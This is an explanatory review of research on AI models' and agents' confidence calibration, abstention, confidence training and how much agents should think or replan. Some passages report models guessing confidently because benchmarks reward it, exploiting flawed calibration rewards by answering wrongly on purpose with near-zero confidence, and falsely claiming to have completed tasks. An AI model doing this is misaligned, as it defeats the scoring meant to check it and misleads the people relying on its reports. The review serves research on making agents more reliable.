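On single factual questions, models trained to reason are better at judging how likely they are to be right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training, on six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

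Greater accuracy doesn't explain the gain in calibration. Qwen2.5-32B answered 72 per cent of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.129. A reasoning model derived from it answered 73 per cent correctly, with an error of 0.042. Qwen2.5-32B gave one of its two highest confidence ratings to more than 80 per cent of its answers.

The researchers then removed parts of the written reasoning and asked the models again for their answers and confidence. Removing the passages where the model explored alternatives or backtracked raised the calibration error from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning. Removing the passage where the model explicitly assessed its own confidence raised it only to 0.063. Reasoning seems to improve calibration mainly because the model considers other answers. On one question about ancient Athens, for example, a model's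 confidence in "Cleisthenes" dropped when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Forcing the models to continue reasoning after they had finished didn't reliably improve calibration further.

Yoon and colleagues note that the reasoning models still rarely gave a confidence below 55 per cent. On a harder set of questions, the Qwen reasoning model got only 49 per cent right and had a calibration error of 0.195.

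In the coding experiment by Barkan and colleagues, reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their own success, and sometimes they were worse. GPT-5.1's final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than its first ones when reasoning was off, but not when it was set to medium. A model can think of a few rival answers to a trivia question, but whether a repair works may depend on a part of the program that the agent never read, and reasoning about the files it did read would not reveal that.

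Reasoning can also make models worse at recognising that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. The shop's developer would introduce a false premise by asking "why did the new login page break the site?" when nobody had changed the page. Reasoning training reduced the models' ability to decline unanswerable questions by 24 per cent on average. This ability fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers train these models on most.

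Models can still be better calibrated on trivia, where every question has an answer and they only have to judge whether they found it. Training probably rewards a model for reaching an answer far more often than for concluding that there isn't one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to state it. If so, part of the problem is that models don't report what they can detect. Both studies are from mid-2025.

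### Has overconfidence shrunk?

There is good evidence that calibration has improved on single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5, answering 76 per cent of 200 questions correctly compared with 74.5 per cent, but its calibration error was about half as large, at 0.069 compared with 0.141.

The evidence on agents is harder to interpret because the tests use different tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.19 for GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks, a little over half of GPT-5.2-Codex's error before it started its software repairs. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had models forecast their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two small models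 with 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 to 41 points.

On individual tasks, a model's forecast may depend little on its own ability. GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success on a task about secure network connections, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen never solved it. On the harder set, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

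The small models were also worse at recognising success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues showed each model 32 of Qwen's attempts at every task and asked it to pick the one most likely to have worked. On the easier set, Qwen picked a successful attempt 54 per cent of the time and GLM 65 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a random choice and 85 per cent for a perfect judge.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the most surprising result for a recent model. In preliminary experiments, agents rewrote a program from scratch, using only its documentation and a working copy that they could run but not read, and then estimated their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, released later, also overrated itself, sometimes estimating a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. But Claude Opus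 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5 may be no better at predicting its own scores than Opus 4.8 was. Opus 4.8 passed about 65 per cent of the tests and Opus 5 about 97 per cent, so a model that always predicted 85 would be 20 points too high with Opus 4.8's results and 12 points too low with Opus 5's. Two of Opus 5's results fit this explanation, since it predicted 86 for programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. It did lower its estimate to about 70 for an especially hard task, rewriting the programming language PHP, but it scored only 7. Sol also predicted about 70 on that task and scored 14.5.

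Comparisons between generations of models need the same caution. When models succeed more often, the gap between confidence and success can close even if their judgement stays the same. Better discrimination would be more convincing evidence of progress, but recent studies of agents have found little sign of it.

More information about the task may improve an agent's predictions more than a newer model would. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their scores on long, specialised tasks, and that fuller information about the task reduced both the average error and the spread of errors. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the extra information was the agent's own work, which didn't reliably help.

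Developers' own tests of recent models show mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. On factual questions, however, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

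Overconfidence has therefore probably shrunk for the strongest models, but it hasn't disappeared, and some of the improvement comes from the models doing better work rather than knowing themselves better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 only on how well they judge time, so their results don't show whether those models can tell good work from bad.

### Are people any better?

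On short questions, people and models seem about equally good at predicting their own success. ConfidenceBench included one human tester, whose calibration error (0.053) was lower than any model's and whose Brier score (0.105) was slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.6's (0.103), but one person can't represent people in general. Barkan and colleagues cite a larger comparison by Cash and colleagues, who used trivia and hand-drawn pictures and found that models predicted their own success about as well as people did, or better. Neither comparison covers long coding tasks, for which Barkan and colleagues considered human tests too expensive.

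*Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026) is the nearest comparison with agents' claims about finished work. In this study, 203 students reported which programming tasks they had mastered and then had to demonstrate them in an oral examination. While 159 of them could demonstrate every task they had reported, the other 44 made 208 false claims in total. The least accurate tenth of the students made 67 per cent of those false claims.

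Most of the students were reliable and a few were very unreliable, whereas all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were overconfident. But the students had an easier job, because they answered yes or no instead of giving a probability, could leave out any task they doubted, and knew that an examiner would check.

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents mostly overestimate it. On the program-rewriting tasks, GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tended to answer "about an hour and a half" whatever the task was. Opus came much closer on average, predicting 99 minutes and taking 85, because it happened to work for about that long.

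## Can an agent's confidence be made accurate?

Developers can adjust an agent's stated confidence afterwards or train the model to state it more accurately. Both approaches remove much of the overconfidence, at least on tasks like those used for the adjustment or training, but neither reliably teaches an agent to tell its successes from its failures.

### Why models learn to guess

Suppose the agent in the shop can't find the cause of the login fault. It can admit this, or it can change a line that looks suspicious and say it fixed the fault. Most benchmarks give no credit for the admission, but full credit for the guess if it happens to work.

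Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model never gains by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, use this kind of scoring.

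They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

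Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and both solve the same 60. On the other 40, the first agent says it doesn't know, while the second guesses and gets 8 right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the first agent scores 60 and the second 68. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, the first still scores 60, but the second loses 96 points for its 32 wrong answers and scores −28.

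OpenAI concedes in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark affects models' behaviour only if developers train or select models for high scores. Developers probably do this, and reinforcement learning often uses the same scoring as its reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. That reward would help to explain why reasoning training made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

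A more serious difficulty is that a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't help it judge when to. GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success for its finished repairs at 73 per cent on average, but only 35 per cent succeeded. With a threshold of 50 per cent, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, such an agent would presumably submit most of its repairs and lose points overall.

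An agent doing real work also rarely has to choose between giving an answer and saying "I don't know". The shop's developer would learn more from "the login page works, but I haven't checked the reset page". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't account for other ways models can express doubt, such as asking a question or leaving out a detail. *Nature* published a version of their paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

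### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A developer who knows that an agent is overconfident can replace its stated confidence with its past success rate at that confidence level. Suppose an agent states 90 per cent confidence on 100 tasks and succeeds at 60 of them, then states 70 per cent on another 100 and succeeds at 40. The developer would then treat a stated 90 per cent as 60 per cent and a stated 70 per cent as 40 per cent. On those 200 tasks, this reduces expected calibration error from 0.30 to zero.

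The agent's AUROC is 0.60 both before and after, because the correction keeps the tasks in the same order. If the agent had said 90 per cent on every task, the correction could only have replaced that number with the overall success rate of 50. (An agent that is consistently more confident when it fails is an exception, since a developer could reverse the order.)

The correction also assumes that the agent and its jobs will stay similar. If the developer gives the agent harder jobs, on which it reports 90 per cent confidence but succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the corrected figure of 60 per cent is still 40 points too high. If the developer installs a better model, the old correction subtracts too much and the corrected figure is too low.

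Temperature scaling, a common version of this method, fits a single number, T, and in its simplest form divides the logarithm of the odds by T. With T = 2, a confidence of 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1). Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to agents' average token probability at the last step. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it cut calibration error from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610. On the much harder HLE questions, the error fell only from 0.686 to 0.436. Dividing the log-odds can lower confidence towards 50 per cent but never below it, so it helps little on tasks that agents nearly always fail.

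### Using the whole attempt

To improve discrimination, a correction needs more information than the stated number. The 48 features in Zhang and colleagues' *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (January 2026) come from the token probabilities of the entire attempt, and they fall into four groups:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
- its level at the first and last steps
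- the length of the attempt, in steps and tokens

The calibrator multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)

The function σ is the same S-shaped function as in the model of planning abilities, and b is a constant that raises or lowers every estimate. The researchers fit the weights to past attempts with known outcomes. One version of the calibrator sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. This simple model suits the small datasets, which have at most 500 attempts each. With 100 to 400 attempts, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks that take the raw probabilities as input.

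The agents answered questions by writing Python code that could call tools such as web search. Seven of the eight datasets cover facts, mathematics, science and other reasoning. The eighth, GAIA, has 165 tasks for general assistants, which often involve several tools and documents. On GPQA, the calibrator reached an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.593 for the agents' stated confidence, so it was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The most useful features varied by dataset. On GPQA they came mostly from the first and last steps, while on simple factual questions they were spread more evenly across the steps.

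Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a calibrator fitted to one dataset works on another without further training. The table compares this calibrator with one fitted to the target dataset.

| Fitted to | Used on | Error, target's own calibrator | Error, transferred | AUROC, own | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
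| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

In the last row, the transferred calibrator matched HLE's own calibrator on discrimination, ranking the HLE attempts equally well, but it was poorly calibrated, with probabilities about 50 points off. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to different patterns of reasoning. Since the ranking was no worse, a simpler explanation is that the calibrator had learned a success rate from MMLU-Pro that was far too high for HLE. If so, lowering the constant b would correct much of the error, but the developer would need some HLE results to know how far to lower it.

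For the hardest test, the researchers fitted one calibrator to the seven other datasets and used it on GAIA. Its calibration error was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator fitted to GAIA itself. They present this as a step towards a universal reliability layer for agents. But the transferred calibrator's Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always giving 50 per cent confidence. The calibrator fitted to GAIA had a slightly better Brier score, 0.233, and a higher AUROC, 0.686 compared with 0.647.

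### Paying a model for accurate confidence

Instead of correcting a model's confidence, developers can change what they reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence c, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual point for a correct answer:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer scores 1 if it is correct with 100 per cent confidence, −1 if it is wrong with 100 per cent confidence, and 0 if it is wrong with zero confidence.

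If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × (−c²) = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating the true probability, which makes the last term zero. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by finding the answer most likely to be right.

Some rewards for accurate confidence let a model score higher by failing on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, a nonsense answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score of 0, while an honest attempt with an even chance of success gets −0.25. Adding a point for correctness fixes this for the Brier penalty, but not for every scoring rule. For example, a logarithmic reward might give 1 + ln(c) for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. A model with a 20 per cent chance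 of being right would then average about −0.30 if it tried and reported its confidence honestly. It could get almost 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating almost no confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn to exploit flawed rewards in this way on practical datasets.

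Tan and colleagues also connect this training to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. In their argument, a model states its confidence, and the grader then draws a threshold t at random. If the confidence is above t, the grader scores the answer with the penalty t / (1 − t). Otherwise, the grader treats the answer as "I don't know". Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the score over thresholds rewards both honest confidence and correct answers. If the grader draws low thresholds more often than high ones, with density 2(1 − t), the average is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

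Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty about the answers. They then tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
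|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row shows how the guessing incentive can affect a model's confidence. In both tests, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers and the AUROC is 0.50, as they would be for a model that claimed 100 per cent confidence in every answer. The Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little or no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the error was still 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is high, but discrimination fell much less than the classifier's did.

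The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence, but most of the improvement evidently came from the reward. When the researchers had it skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and it used less than half as many tokens. The model trained only for correctness barely improved when asked to write such an analysis, and its error was still 0.34.

Results on mathematics were more mixed. The Brier reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy. The separate classifier matched that error and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. Training the model on some written analyses beforehand also raised its AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

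### When a model has never learned to say 30 per cent

Discrimination doesn't always improve. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard problem set than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

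They trace this to the model's habits before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, each update changes the model's tendency to state a particular value in proportion to

π × (u − J),

where π is how often the model already states that value, u is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the model's average reward. If the right answer is 30 per cent but the model says that once in a thousand attempts, the push towards it is at most a thousandth of what it could be. The model instead learns to choose among its few favourite high values, which can correct the average without separating right answers from wrong ones.

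Their solution is to train the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They have it attempt each question 50 times and set the target confidence for each attempt halfway between the question's success rate and that attempt's result, counted as 100 per cent if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, the correct attempts get a target of 70 per cent and the wrong ones get 20 per cent. Over all 50 attempts, the targets average 40 per cent, which matches the success rate. The model learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. This preparation improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

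Damani and colleagues may have seen AUROC rise on HotpotQA without such preparation because they started instead with a base model that had not yet been trained to reason. Missing paragraphs are also probably easier to notice than flaws in a proof.

### Rewarding every step by the final outcome

These methods train confidence in a single answer. An agent takes many steps, and it's often unclear whether a particular step was correct, so Hathidara scores the confidence at each step by whether the whole attempt succeeds. If Y is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, a confidence of c at any step earns 1 − (c − Y)². In the shop, an agent that gave its confidence as 80 per cent after reading the log would earn 0.96 if customers could log in at the end, and 0.36 if they couldn't.

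In the main experiment, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task in a batch. A step received more credit for being part of a successful attempt and for having a better confidence score than the task average. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with an extra term that either discouraged confidence close to 0 or 100 per cent or rewarded confidence that differed from the task average.

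| Measure | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

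The agents' calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with training, but much of what they learned was that they usually fail. Their average confidence fell from 47.5 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. Only 5.7 per cent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer. An agent that always reported 5.7 per cent confidence would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents' scores.

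After training, between 56 and 66 per cent of the agents' most confident early steps (the top tenth) came from successful attempts, up from 49 per cent. A control rewarded only for correct format showed no such gain. The agents also recognised difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

Training did not make the agents detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Only 7 to 13 tasks had mixed outcomes both before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. The reward may also favour learning about tasks over learning about individual attempts. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step, and nothing in the group distinguishes one attempt from another. Hathidara suggests that agents need a training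 signal that directly compares attempts at the same task.

Even the better recognition of tasks had limited practical value. If a developer ran only the half of the tasks on which the agent's early confidence was highest, the agent would succeed at about 36 per cent of them before training and 35 to 36 per cent after.

In TextWorld, another text simulation, within-task discrimination improved by 0.070 over the first three steps, but not over whole attempts. Hathidara could not establish whether this improvement came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating its confidence in the right format more often. The pooled AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld also rose slightly, from 0.697 to 0.729, but this difference is small enough to be chance.

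### Larger models and real jobs

The training experiments by Damani, Wang, Hathidara and their colleagues used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Training may work better on larger models if they contain more information about their own weaknesses, or worse if their tendency to state high confidence is harder to change. Correction after the fact has been tested more widely. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator made confidence more accurate on simple factual questions for all six models tested, including GPT-4.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. It needs token probabilities, so it can't be used on models whose developers don't release them.

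*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) extends training beyond simulated households to a multi-turn personal-assistant task. The agent predicts its result, then learns from the gap between the prediction and what happened. This improved both performance and calibration, and the gains were consistent across model sizes.

All these methods require a record of which attempts succeeded, and a simulator can provide that exactly. For the login fault, the training program would probably have to rely on the shop's tests. If those tests use only lowercase addresses, the program would reward the agent for being confident in a repair that still locks out every customer who types a capital letter.

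## How much should an agent think, and how far ahead should it plan?

An agent can use its confidence to decide whether to keep thinking or start acting. Thinking takes time and tokens, and replanning can discard useful work, so either is worthwhile only when the likely improvement outweighs the time, tokens or work lost.

### The decision rule

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, state this rule for an agent that already has a plan and could replace it. The benefit of replanning is

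expected future reward with a new plan − expected future reward with the current plan,

and the cost is

cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability.

The last term is there because an agent that keeps changing its plan may go back and forth without finishing anything. The term grows as the agent replans more often and as its plans get worse.

Suppose the agent in the shop is about to spend 20 minutes rewriting the password check. It could first spend 2 minutes rereading the log and the code, which would show whether the password check is at fault. If its plan is right with probability p, the review saves (1 − p) × 20 minutes on average, so it is worth doing when p is below 90 per cent. If p is actually 60 per cent, the 2-minute review saves 8 minutes on average. But an overconfident agent that puts p at 95 per cent expects the review to save only 1 minute, so it starts editing without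 it.

Calibration alone would not make the agent efficient. If it reported 60 per cent confidence in every plan, it would review them all, including the good ones. To save effort, it also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in good plans than in bad ones. Discrimination has been weak in most tests of agents.

The agent also needs to know how much thinking would help, which is not the same as how hard the task is, since thinking can't reveal what is in a file the agent hasn't opened. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Plan and Budget*, model this by dividing a problem into parts. After b tokens of reasoning, the uncertainty left in a part is

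c / b^β,

where c is its initial uncertainty and β is how quickly reasoning reduces it. If β is 1 for every part, the best division gives each part tokens in proportion to the square root of c. A part with four times the initial uncertainty of another should get twice the tokens. When β differs between parts, some very hard ones should get fewer tokens than moderately hard ones, because the tokens do more good elsewhere.

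Nobody can observe c or β directly, so the researchers have a small model divide the question and rate the parts, then give more of the budget to the early parts, where they expect the most uncertainty. They report accuracy gains of up to 70 per cent and token savings of up to 39 per cent with four models from 2025.

When other people rely on a plan, changing it also makes work for them. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models a plan that somebody has to review after every revision. In this model, an agent will revise its plan at nearly every disturbance if replanning takes no effort and the review work doesn't count against the agent. The shop's developer would get a stream of requests to approve slightly different repairs.

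### Thinking too much and too little

An agent overthinks when it continues reasoning that no longer helps, and underthinks when it stops too soon. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, concludes that models often do both, writing long reasoning for easy problems and too little for hard ones. As reasoning gets longer, accuracy often rises and then falls.

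The survey also notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. This is weak evidence that length causes mistakes, since hard problems lead to both. Following the answer within a single attempt is more informative. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares the full reasoning with the shortest opening portion from which the correct answer could be recovered, and finds that the full reasoning was much longer, especially in mathematics. Among models that also read images, the average excess ranged from 5 statements, for a model trained to predict difficulty, to 15.

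A model could not have saved all of that effort, because it doesn't detect when it has first reached the right answer. Some of the later reasoning may be checking, which is useful when the first answer is wrong but can also do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined cases in which a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in 67.5 per cent of them the change seemed to come from genuine reconsideration. The study covers only open-weight models on mathematics and science.

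Agents can also waste effort on unnecessary actions. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) ran small models in the same agent on GAIA's assistant tasks and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On MATH-500, the agent averaged 0.39 tool calls per problem, although it rarely needed outside information. Phi-4-reasoning took 181 seconds per problem, compared with 70 for Qwen3.5-4B, and hit its token limit 482 times. A model that runs out of tokens may never give an answer, so overthinking can reduce accuracy as well as waste time. The survey describes a related failure, "analysis paralysis", in which an agent keeps complicating its plan but doesn't carry it out.

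Lin and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on reasoning, the obvious remedy for overthinking, causes underthinking on hard problems. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes drawbacks of other methods. Some systems use long reasoning only for problems that look hard, but they then have little control over its length. Compressing the reasoning afterwards shortens the context, but the model has already generated the tokens. Early-exit methods instead try to stop the model while it is reasoning.

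### Who sets the effort?

In June 2025, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that models should eventually match their reasoning to the difficulty of a problem by themselves, but that users were still doing this with buttons and menus. By late 2026, the leading companies let the user choose a general level of effort and the model decide how much to think within it.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels, from low to max. For each request, Claude decides whether to think and for how long. The default level is high for most models and medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Developers can cap a response's total length but can't set a separate limit on thinking.

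In a loop of tool calls, Claude usually does most of its reasoning at the first request after the user's message. It may skip thinking when it only has to process a tool result, even at the highest thinking level. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. This saves effort on routine steps, but it could be a problem if a result that contradicts the plan arrives after fifty commands.

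OpenAI offers up to seven levels of reasoning effort, from none to max, depending on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, doesn't allow "none". At every level, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks. The company recommends the second-highest level, xhigh, only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Google used to let developers set a maximum number of thinking tokens. For Gemini 3 it introduced levels instead, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes as relative guidelines rather than guarantees.

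These settings can affect more than reasoning. When Anthropic introduced the effort setting for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it noted that at lower effort the model also tends to make fewer tool calls and act without first explaining a plan. A developer who lowers the effort to save money may also get an agent that checks its work less.

Changing the effort level during a task can invalidate the processed copy of the prompt, which the companies store so that the model doesn't have to process it again at every step. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low makes the model reprocess 3,546 tokens. For an agent with a long history, this could cancel the saving from lower effort. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a way to change effort partway through a conversation without losing the stored copy, though Anthropic's is still a test version.

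Telling a model to think less is unreliable. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 kept thinking at medium effort or above even when instructed to answer directly without deliberating. A model can also check too much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra may run broader tests than a small coding task requires. If the agent in the shop changes one line, testing the whole program may be excessive, but testing only the login page would miss the same fault in the password reset.

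The companies' guides explain what the settings are meant to do but offer little evidence about how closely the models' effort matches the difficulty of each step.

Developers can also discourage unnecessary thinking during training by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token. If success earns 1 point and each token loses 0.0001, another 2,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. This applies the decision rule without anyone having to label problems as easy or hard.

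If the penalty for thinking is too strong, the model learns to stop thinking. Paglieri and colleagues first tried penalties for long responses and frequent planning, which often produced agents that never planned. In a later test, they subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 points for each token of a plan. The agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, and their scores hardly changed.

### Why planning at every step can hurt

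That test was part of a larger study of how often an agent should plan. Paglieri and colleagues used two simulated environments. In the first, an agent moves through a network of points to reach a target and can see only the nearby connections. The second is Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures.

The researchers ran Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, 100 times in each environment. Depending on the condition, it wrote a new plan before every action, at fixed intervals or never. In both environments, it did best when it replanned at intermediate intervals, such as every four steps.

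In the network, the researchers counted how often the agent returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned before every action did this most, apparently because it kept writing new plans that sent it back. An agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, so having a plan evidently made the agent more consistent, as long as it kept the plan for a while.

The harness may have caused some of the trouble. It kept only the last 16 observations and deleted the old plan whenever the agent wrote a new one, so the agent couldn't see the plan it had just abandoned. An agent that remembered its earlier reasoning might change plans less often, but the study didn't test this.

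*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) reports the opposite result for a simulated block-pushing robot that does not use a language model. The robot did best when it replanned at every step, but much of the advantage may have come from extra computation, because it did about as well when it replanned every four steps and searched for longer each time.

The same problem affects part of the language-model result. An agent that plans every four steps also writes more than one that never plans, so its advantage may come from the extra reasoning rather than the timing. But extra reasoning can't explain why planning at every step did worse, since that agent wrote the most.

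Replanning at fixed intervals is still crude, because the best time to replan depends on what the agent has just learned. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replans only when the partner does something that contradicts its expectations. It usually made only a few new plans per episode. Agents using simpler rules, such as replanning every ten steps, could earn similar rewards, but they typically made tens of new plans and sometimes more than a hundred.

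In the shop example, the agent does not need to replan when the login fails on the test copy, because it expected that failure. It should replan when it finds that the program never reaches the password check. Replanning only when there is a reason also limits delays on long jobs, because replanning gets slower as the agent's history grows (*When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, 2026).

New information can help an agent make a much better plan. When web agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) replanned after exploring a site, they completed significantly more of their subgoals. Yet their new plans resembled human plans less, and for plans in ordinary language the share of perfect matches fell from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent can carry a plan out.

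### Teaching an agent when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues first tried telling the model to plan only when necessary, but it tended to plan either every time or never. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate 1,024 recorded games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals. After that, they trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, but only in Crafter.

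After both stages, the agent that could plan outperformed one that had learned from the same games with the plans removed. It also learned to write shorter plans and follow each one for longer. In one game, it interrupted its work to find food when its health was low, then made a new plan to continue.

Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning produced a worse agent when the model could plan than when it could only act. This supports Lambert's expectation that laboratories would have to show models examples of good planning first.

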